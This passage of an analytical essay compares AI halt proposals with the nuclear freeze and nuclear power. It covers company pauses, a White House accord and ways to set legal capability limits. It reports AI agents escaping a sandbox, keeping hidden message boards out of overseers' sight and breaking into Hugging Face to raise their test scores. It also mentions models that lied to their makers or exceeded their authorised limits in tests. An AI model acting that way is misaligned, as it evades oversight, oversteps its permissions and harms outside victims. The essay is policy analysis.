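An AI halt would be easier to enforce in one respect, because advanced development depends on very few companies. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, argues that two American companies dominate the most advanced work and that others will find it hard to catch up. Nearly all of the best AI chips come from one manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, which depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The largest data centres use as much electricity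 as a city and are hard to hide. Enforcing a nuclear freeze in 1982 would have required monitoring missile factories, shipyards and test sites inside a closed military state.

This concentration would help a government stop new training runs, but it would not help with models that developers have already released for anyone to copy. The government would also have to decide to act. Controls on chips could make a halt enforceable, but the companies with the most to lose from those controls are among the richest in the world, and the president listens to them.

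### What users would lose

Nuclear warheads gave citizens no benefit in daily life except, for those who believed in deterrence, some protection from other warheads. ChatGPT, by contrast, has about 100 million paying customers, which PYMNTS puts at 8.5% of its weekly users, implying a total of roughly 1.2 billion. Businesses also depend on AI. According to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026), Anthropic counts more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, among customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over a year.

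Most halt proposals would let people keep the AI tools they already have. The Future of Life Institute's statement says that AI tools may bring health and prosperity, and if the prohibition it calls for took effect tomorrow, office workers could still use the current Claude and ChatGPT. The nuclear freeze would similarly have left existing arsenals in place.

The larger loss from a halt would be products that nobody has built yet. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. Opponents of the nuclear freeze could not make a comparable appeal, because new missiles would not treat disease. Nobody can check Amodei's forecast, and AI systems well short of superintelligence might deliver much of the benefit. But patients who might have lived draw sympathy in any debate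 about a halt, and halt advocates have to answer with equally hypothetical deaths from an AI catastrophe.

Investors would notice a halt long before users did. At the top of its first proposed price range, Anthropic would have been worth about $1.02 trillion, or fifteen times a year's sales at its recent pace. Buyers at that price are paying for future models, so a halt would probably cut the value of their shares even if every existing service stayed online. Many of them didn't choose to buy, because index funds must hold the stock once it joins the indexes they follow. A halt might therefore cost ordinary savers money, and they would complain to their representatives.

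### The builders tell the story themselves

AI executives warn the public that the technology they are selling might destroy civilisation, which Cold War arms makers did not do about their own products. Scientists, including some who had built the first bombs, did give such warnings about nuclear weapons, but Oppenheimer's committee had no financial stake in the hydrogen bomb.

Amodei's warnings grew stronger during 2026. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), published in January, opens with the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence. Amodei wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power". He also warned against "doomerism", and said that in 2023 and 2024 some people worried about AI had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them.

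In February, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is the reasoning of a side in an assurance game that fears being the only one to stop.

By September Amodei thought the whole industry had to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and agents built by OpenAI had broken into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents might take over much of the internet.

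He also said he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks. Studying them for signs of danger, he said, would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. He thought researchers could use an extra year or two with today's models to greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable explanation for his change of mind, but it also means he would have let companies reach the dangerous stage before slowing them.

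Amodei proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies coordinate their pace, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His essay links to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of AI companies. Their support matters because a company can't train a model without them.

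The rival executives Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all expressed support, and Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. According to Alberto, Trump refused on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". China objected that a slowdown organised by American companies would preserve an American lead. The Cold War comparison can therefore also discourage restraint.

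On 30 November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, admit evaluators, and observe speed limits on self-improvement. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, that the technology has benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building it if the company ever stopped believing that it could be built safely.

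Amodei rejects the idea that AI development carries a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks much depends on who builds it and how. His view is therefore a real example of the careful company's reasoning in the earlier payoff calculation. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi complains that Amodei asserts that AI can be built safely without arguing for it or explaining how Anthropic would find out if it were wrong. The blogger also wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. His answer would show whether he objects only to stopping alone or to stopping at all, since he has given reasons of both kinds.

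Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They ask for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and for companies to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each new level of capability. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. But they want to base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories, according to a Turkish report, Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*. Altman and Brockman do not say who would enforce the limits.

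### What the companies paused

Both companies have delayed some of their work, something the nuclear freeze campaign never got from Reagan. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August, after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox (an isolated environment for testing software), OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and moved resources to safety work. The table lists each delay alongside the work the company continued.

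| Company and date | What it held back | What it kept doing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training that prepares its latest models for release, for two weeks | Launched its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in early September |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models; public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Launched the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra in October |
| Anthropic, November | The start of its next model's main training run, until at least January | Released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November |
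| Anthropic, November | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones, for 14 days | Safety and security research with the same model |

OpenAI's September pause followed security failures, and the company says it came "at a real competitive cost". The Wall Street Journal reported that month that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. Webtekno says it is unclear whether the pause has ended. Amodei says Anthropic's delay did not follow any incident. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

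Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), who wants development to stop altogether, compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had thought Amodei was proposing to slow from 90 km/h to 50, but now thinks 85 would be more accurate.

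Häggström supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Amodei thinks a delay of a year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Six waits of 60 to 90 days under the proposed law would add 12 to 18 months, which might be enough, but six voluntary waits of 14 days would add only 84 days. These totals are upper limits, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

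### The White House accord

Trump answered the calls for a slowdown with a voluntary agreement. On 29 September he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the unveiling, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*).

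The companies agreed to deadlines under the accord when they met officials again on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum controls in place by 31 January 2027. The controls are supposed to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that January date.

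These milestones do not limit what a company may build or how fast. They might prevent some accidents, and auditors could one day check a stricter agreement. But each company hires its own auditor, whereas under the INF Treaty Soviet inspectors stood outside an American missile plant. Even the evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have invited in do not get the full employee-like access the companies promised, according to thezvi, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

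### Sincere or self-serving

Some readers think Amodei's warnings are sincere. After his January essay, saanyaojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejected the familiar charge that he was frightening people to protect his market position, and argued that he felt obliged to describe what he thinks is coming. His record partly supports this. He was working on AI risks by 2016, years before he had a company to promote. Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei says the company probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result.

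Others see the warnings as good for business. Quartz thought the January essay also read as "a positioning statement". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers to go public when Amodei called for slower progress, and that Musk's xAI had recently raised $20 billion. A warning that a product could overpower humanity also advertises its power to customers. Safety laws may burden small competitors more than large ones, and a slowdown would help whoever is ahead when it starts.

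The most detailed case for this reading is *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by Tech Trenches. It points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run or will see the day it begins. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, as a risk to investors. After the listing, Amodei presented the delay as an example of caution, and everything the company had to sell that quarter came out on time. The shares rose by 7 or 8% that morning, but an index provider was adding the stock that day and index funds had to buy it.

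OpenAI also had a commercial reason to slow down, since a pause in training can free chips for paying customers. When Altman told staff in September that he might coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, the company was short of computing capacity and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

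The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus are inconclusive. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO* that the company told investors "no single insurer" might be able to cover an AI catastrophe. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, so the company probably means it. But companies also list every danger they can think of so that investors cannot later claim they were misled.

The withheld releases are better evidence, because they cost money. Marketing alone would not explain why Anthropic gave up four months with Mythos or why OpenAI shelved a flagship model. OpenAI's sales have been flat since about the time of its September pause, which is consistent with its claim that pausing hurts it competitively, though price cuts or Anthropic's products could also be the cause. The executives probably do fear what they describe, but they probably also choose remedies their companies can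 afford, since people easily believe that what helps their employer helps everyone.

The executives' sincerity matters less to halt advocates than it might seem. If Amodei is sincere, he believes that a careful company lowers the risk by staying at the front, so he will keep building. His warnings can persuade people that AI is dangerous, and they may be more convincing than a campaigner's because he sells the technology. But he also recommends developing it further under better rules, and anyone who trusts his judgement of the danger has some reason to trust that recommendation too.

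### *The China Syndrome* and nuclear reactors

Civilian nuclear power is in one respect a closer precedent than the missile treaties, because private companies built it for profit and households used the electricity. It was also the subject of a frightening film, *The China Syndrome*, which opened in American cinemas on 16 March 1979. Jane Fonda plays a television reporter whose crew secretly films a near-disaster at a Californian nuclear plant. A control-room supervisor, played by Jack Lemmon, discovers that a contractor faked the safety X-rays of the plant's welds. He seizes the control room to get the story out, and police shoot him. In one scene a physicist warns that a meltdown could make an area "the size of Pennsylvania" uninhabitable.

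Twelve days after the film opened, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread their instruments and reduced the cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Very little radiation escaped, but the governor advised pregnant women and small children nearby to leave, and more than 100,000 people left. In CBS polls, the share of Americans in favour of building more nuclear plants fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in April 1979. Because the film and the accident came so close together, polls can't separate their effects, though the accident's was surely larger.

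Orders for new nuclear plants in the United States collapsed four years before the film, though people sometimes credit that spring with ending their construction. According to the US Energy Information Administration, American utilities ordered more than 100 reactors from 1972 to 1974 but only 13 from 1975 to 1978, and they eventually cancelled every one of these ordered after 1973. By early 1979, fear could have prevented only about three orders a year. Utilities ordered no more reactors until 2008.

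They had practical reasons. Before the 1973 oil crisis, American electricity use had grown by about 7% a year, and utilities had ordered plants expecting this to continue. Growth then fell by more than half, while interest rates and building costs rose. In *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), the energy analyst Charles Komanoff estimated that between 1971 and 1978 the cost of building a nuclear plant rose by 142% after inflation, compared with 68% for a coal plant.

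Public fear contributed to those costs well before people could cite a film or an accident. Regulators tightened safety rules throughout the 1970s, partly because scientists and local opponents pressed them to, and each change could mean redesigning a half-built plant.

The effect of fear is easier to see after Three Mile Island. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and then required expensive changes. It also required evacuation plans for the surrounding area, which gave local governments a way to object. Officials on Long Island refused to take part in an evacuation plan for the Shoreham plant. Its owner finished the plant at a cost of more than $5 billion but never ran it commercially, and agreed in 1989 to close it.

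Shoreham was unusual, though. Utilities completed dozens of reactors already under construction, and the number in operation rose from about 70 in 1979 to 112 in 1990. France went on ordering reactors after the accident and by 1990 got about three quarters of its electricity from them. A state-owned utility built the plants there, and the government wanted independence from imported oil. The effect of the same fears depended heavily on who was paying and what the alternatives cost.

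Shoreham gives halt advocates some encouragement, because it shows that a frightened public can stop a finished commercial project even after its owner has spent billions. But utilities in 1979 were already trying to avoid building reactors, and they could supply their customers with the same electricity by burning coal. AI companies, by contrast, are reporting much higher sales than a year ago even as they cut prices, and each expects to lose customers to a rival if it stops improving its models.

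Private insurers would not cover a major reactor accident in the 1950s, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped what the industry would have to pay and made the government responsible for most of the coverage. Without the act, utilities might have built few reactors or none. Anthropic has told investors that it faces a similar gap in insurance, and Amodei says that AI laws should leave companies' existing liability intact. A legislature could make some AI projects too risky to finance just by refusing to cap that liability, without having to agree on what superintelligence is.

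Investment in AI could also fall for other reasons. Cyprus Mail reports that higher borrowing costs have made investors more cautious and that analysts expect AI valuations to fall. If they do, a film or an accident could influence AI companies more than it would have in 2026, because some of their backers would already want to spend less.

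## A disaster without a past example or an agreed threshold

Viewers of *The Day After* already knew from Hiroshima and Nagasaki that nuclear bombs destroy cities, and most pictured a nuclear war in roughly the same way. Those who came away wanting fewer missiles were asking for something inspectors could count. People who warn about superintelligence have no past example to cite and no agreed threshold to point to.

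### What Hiroshima showed

The atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki had killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of 1945. Survivors described the flash, the burns and the radiation sickness, and scientists measured how far the fires had spread. Peter Watkins took many details of *The War Game* from accounts of Hiroshima and of the firestorms in Dresden and Hamburg, so he could point to real events if viewers thought he was exaggerating.

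But the bombings did not show that a nuclear war was unwinnable. The United States won the war within days of dropping the bombs, and Stalin responded by speeding up his own bomb programme. To see a nuclear war as unwinnable, people had to imagine both sides using thousands of much larger weapons, which has never happened. So those who told stories of nuclear catastrophe were extrapolating too, but from an effect that grows fairly predictably, since more bombs burn more cities.

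Harm from AI may not grow in proportion to its capability. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. If they are right, AI could do little harm for years and then kill everyone, and film-makers would have no equivalent of Hiroshima to draw on.

### Why a warning might not help

Some people expect a smaller disaster to provide the missing example. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that deadly mistakes by military AI "will happen repeatedly until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He was predicting this, not recommending it, and wanted governments to prepare "before paying a terrible price". Others place their hope in a warning shot that would frighten people into acting while they still could.

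In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) advise against waiting for a warning shot. They argue that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt that people could survive and learn from. Any disaster that people survive will therefore probably come from a much weaker AI, and people can blame it on something else. Suppose a terrorist used AI to design a plague. AI companies could say that the real danger was terrorists, and that the world urgently needed better AI to fight pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into ignoring its safeguards, the companies could say that a smarter AI would have noticed.

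Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to get used to smaller warnings. They recall that around 2010, some people argued that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its makers or tried to escape. By August 2025, AI models had done both in tests, and the response was "a collective shrug". The models misbehaved only some of the time, in artificial set-ups, so people could easily dismiss each case and would then see a slightly more competent attempt as nothing new.

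Even a shock that everyone notices may change little. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and experts could not rule out a laboratory leak as its source, yet governments did not agree on a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. It also matters whether anyone can find the cause. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. NASA later sent seven crews to land on the moon, and six of them did. When an AI model misbehaves, its developers usually can't trace the cause, and they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare.

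Yudkowsky and Soares allow that politicians might use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, if enough of them were ready to do so. In the same way, American officials who already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government used the attacks of September 2001 as their opportunity, although Iraq was largely unrelated to the attacks. Gorbachev's experience also fits this pattern, since he had proposed abolishing nuclear weapons before the Chernobyl reactor exploded.

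This argument is hard to refute. If the world ignores a warning, that supports the view that warnings fail, and if the world acts, Yudkowsky and Soares can say that people had prepared. But the argument does imply a testable prediction that people will mostly respond to an accident with a weaker AI by fixing problems other than superintelligence.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The agents escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to obtain material that would raise their scores. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, and some 700 joined the attack. Booth (2026) writes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the immediate consequences were limited but that many people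 called it a "warning shot". Muncaster (2026) writes in *OpenAI* that the company later used the same phrase.

A warning came, but people were slow to recognise it. Muncaster recounts that OpenAI's security staff accidentally wiped out the agents' hidden message board during an investigation they opened on 5 July. The staff did not know the board existed, and the agents made another within three days. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that researchers later found a different board, with roughly 18,000 messages, which OpenAI agents had started in May on an obscure German wiki. An OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company.

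A newsletter essay, *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, observes that little about the break-in was new and asks why people took this one seriously. It probably helped that the attack had an outside victim, which reported it to the police before anyone knew whose agents were responsible.

People drew very different lessons from it. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) treated it as a warning to the people who defend hospitals, banks and utilities. The same week, Sam Altman was in Washington pressing for the quick release of a model that had taken part in the hack. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that software sandboxes are notoriously insecure, and that operators of nuclear plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for deception, asked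 what to expect from much more powerful models if nobody could contain this one. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) wanted a ban "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

Sceptics thought the alarm was misplaced. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) argues that OpenAI had not restricted the agents properly and that they simply followed a logical path to an outside server. He blames journalists for accepting an account that makes the industry's products sound powerful. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins calls OpenAI's disclosure "a PR announcement first". OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models were running with reduced safeguards.

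Carelessness explains part of what happened, but the alarm is still reasonable. OpenAI left gaps, and its agents found them and used them for something nobody had asked for. A more capable system would also encounter careless companies.

At first it looked as if the break-in might be ignored. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained soon afterwards that few people seemed ready to face the implications. But within about ten days of OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. By mid-September Martin wrote in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that incidents and warnings had put self-improving AI at the centre of public debate, though he thought commercial and national rivalry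 might still prevent a slowdown. Amodei changed his position partly because of the break-in.

The remedies mostly support Yudkowsky and Soares's view. Companies paused some of their work for weeks, tightened security and signed a voluntary accord on audits and controls. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar has joined Senator Sanders in proposing a ban on superintelligence, but Congress has not passed one. Khlaaf and Miotti described different problems, so their remedies do not conflict, but a company can adopt Khlaaf's and keep building AI.

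Lack of preparation mattered too. The AI Futures Project, a research group that studies where AI is heading, had published a detailed plan for slowing AI by international agreement, but it had no comparable plan for American law when the employees' letter came out. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *How to pace the US frontier* that they spent "the better part of a week" working out proposals, which they call tentative. Since full-time specialists had to improvise, legislators were probably not ready either.

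The break-in was a mild test, because nobody died and most people never noticed any effect. A hospital or power-grid failure that killed hundreds might produce a much stronger demand for a halt, but it might also produce a stronger demand for AI to defend such systems. The Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 shocked Americans at least as much as any film about nuclear war, and their government responded by spending far more on science and rockets.

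### A million movies

When Daniel Kwan contrasted nuclear war's one basic worst case with the "million movies" someone could make about AI, he somewhat overstated how much nuclear storytellers agreed. In *On the Beach* fallout kills people who never saw a bomb, and in *Threads* the survivors freeze and starve. But nearly everyone pictured a flash, a burning city and people in the ruins. *The Day After* could leave out who fired first because every version of the war ends much the same way.

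People disagree about how an AI disaster would end as well as what would cause it. On the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, Tristan Harris used the philosopher Timothy Morton's word "hyper-object" to mean something so spread out that nobody can see all of it at once. His examples were a data centre on nearby farmland, a niece who can't find a job, and a model that rewrites its own code. A planning rule might deal with the data centre but would do nothing about the other two. Ted Tremper found that most people wanted him to tell them one thing about AI so they would never have to think about it again.

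A film-maker could choose one AI disaster to depict, but a detailed story tends to seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. Two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone, but the second group's average was about three times as high because the invasion gave people a reason to imagine the suspension.

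The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction, split equally among 20 possible routes. A film about a laboratory-made cancer, like the one in the Sable story, would then show a route with a 0.5% chance. If a government tightened its rules on biological laboratories and closed that route completely, viewers could reasonably feel that it had dealt with the danger in the film. The remaining risk would still be at least 9.5%, and higher if an AI could switch to another route when one was closed.

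The disaster a storyteller chooses also influences what people ask for. Fallout frightened people in the 1950s, and governments moved their nuclear tests underground. After the break-in at Hugging Face, many experts asked for stronger sandboxes. A vivid accident usually suggests several remedies short of a halt, and a story supports a halt only if its audience believes that none of them would have been enough.

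*The AI Doc* avoided this problem by not choosing a disaster. Aza Raskin praised the film because both optimists and pessimists would recognise their own view in it. This makes the film fair, and it may start conversations that a horror film would not. But it may not change the mind of a viewer who already thinks AI will cure cancer. The phrase "default path" is vague in the same way. Speaking of the military, Liao complains that there are too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war.

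Several stories in which the same failure leads to different disasters would probably work better than either. If developers in each story lose control of a system they don't understand, and the result is a plague in one and a seizure of power in another, viewers will find it harder to believe that new laboratory rules would solve the problem. Storytellers can now base that failure on a real event, though they would still have to invent the ending.

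### Naming the limit

In 1987 negotiators abolished all medium-range missiles, so they did not have to agree on how many were too many. Inspectors could count missiles even though scientists never settled how many warheads would cause a nuclear winter. A halt to AI development needs a definition of the systems it forbids, but people disagree about where the danger begins and how to measure it.

Casar wants to ban "AI too powerful for humans to control". That phrase expresses the worry exactly, but an inspector couldn't apply it until somebody had built the system and tried to control it. A law can instead use a measurable amount of harm. Booth explains that under state laws in California and New York, large AI companies must disclose an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Those thresholds are clear, but so high that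 neither law required OpenAI to disclose the break-in at Hugging Face.

Lifland and colleagues define pacing as controlling when developers build AI "above a specified capability level", so someone must specify that level. OpenAI suggests using perplexity as the measure, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between at each step as it predicts text. A lower number means better predictions. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company does not say where the first limit should be or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it.

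Companies' perplexity scores are hard to compare because each company's software cuts text into pieces differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total surprise of 600 bits, where one bit is the surprise of a coin toss. If the first company's software cuts the passage into 200 pieces, the average is 3 bits per piece and the perplexity is 2³, or 8. If the second company's software cuts it into 300 pieces, the average is 2 bits and the perplexity is 2², or 4. The second model looks much better even though it predicts the passage no better. Companies could correct for this by measuring surprise per character on the same passages. But a model has the same perplexity whether one copy is running or 700 copies are working together, and in July the agents' cooperation was a large part of the danger.

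The superpowers had a similar problem with a 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. American scientists estimated the size of Soviet explosions from distant tremors, but the rock under the main Soviet test site carried tremors better than the rock in Nevada. Some Soviet tests therefore looked larger than they were, and Reagan's government accused Moscow of likely violations. The treaty came into force only in 1990, after the two sides agreed on ways to measure explosions at the test sites.

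According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei sees two ways to write a limit into law. A law could restrict the computing power that companies devote to making models more capable, or it could forbid them to train or use models above a certain capability without adequate safeguards. He prefers the second, with a government agency setting the thresholds. Capability thresholds directly target what people fear, but testers can measure a model's abilities only after at least part of its training is done. An agency can check planned computing power before training starts, which matters to anyone who thinks people would get no second chance after building the first superintelligence.

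### How fast a fixed limit erodes

Some laws already use the amount of computation used in training as a proxy for a model's capability. The European Union presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if that amount exceeds 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's law applies above 10²⁶. These thresholds are easy to check, but researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations.

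Estimates of how quickly AI training becomes more efficient differ a lot. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, found that the computing power needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard had halved every 16 months since 2012. In 2024 the research institute Epoch AI put the halving time for language models at about 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, or a halving every 6 months. All these estimates predate 2026, when, in Amodei's view, AI began to speed up the research itself.

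Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and a dangerous system would take 10²⁷ today, ten times the limit. If the number of operations needed halves every *T* months, developers could build the system within the limit after *T* × log₂10, or about 3.3*T*, months.

| Halving time | Basis | Dangerous system fits within the limit after | Gain in what the limit allows over five years |
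|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | Hernandez and Brown, images | 4.4 years | 13-fold |
| 14 months | Epoch AI, slow end | 3.9 years | 20-fold |
| 8 months | Epoch AI, central estimate | 2.2 years | 180-fold |
| 6 months | Amodei's guess | 1.7 years | 1,000-fold |
| 5 months | Epoch AI, fast end | 1.4 years | 4,100-fold |

The erosion would probably be slower under a real halt, because researchers need a lot of computing power to test new methods, and some methods help only in very large models. UA.News reports that Anthropic has continued smaller-scale research while it delays its next model, and that Amodei expects this to make up for some but by no means all of the delay.

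Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, would weaken the limit, because a small training run can produce abilities that originally took a huge one. Lifland and colleagues say Chinese companies use American models this way. They see this as a reason to slow down even without China, since American companies would then have less capable models for others to copy.

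Supporters of a limit can reply that the largest data centres are hard to hide and that nearly all the best chips come from one manufacturer. This reply is strong at first but weakens as the computation needed for a given capability falls. To perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, a company would need about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which came out in 2022, running at 40% of their top speed. They would use around 45 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. If the computation needed halves every 8 months, the same capability would need only about 1,400 of those chips three years later. They would use about 2 megawatts and fit in an ordinary industrial building. Newer chips would reduce both numbers further.

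Inspectors would then have to rely less on spotting data centres and more on tracking chips. A government could register every advanced chip as it left the factory, but chip makers have already sold millions, and it would not be hard to lose track of 1,400 of them.

A regulator could also keep lowering the limit. With a halving time of 8 months, it would have to cut the limit by about 65% a year to keep pace. An agency can do that for companies in its own country. Two rival governments would have to negotiate each cut or agree on a schedule in advance, without knowing which row of the table applied.

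In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest starting with a very low limit, under which nobody could own more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They would also outlaw research into more efficient methods. The low limit would leave much more room for error, and the research ban would address the efficiency gains that erode it. But the ban would be harder to enforce than anything in the INF Treaty, because a few people could do this research on a modest computer, without a factory or an unusual supply of electricity.
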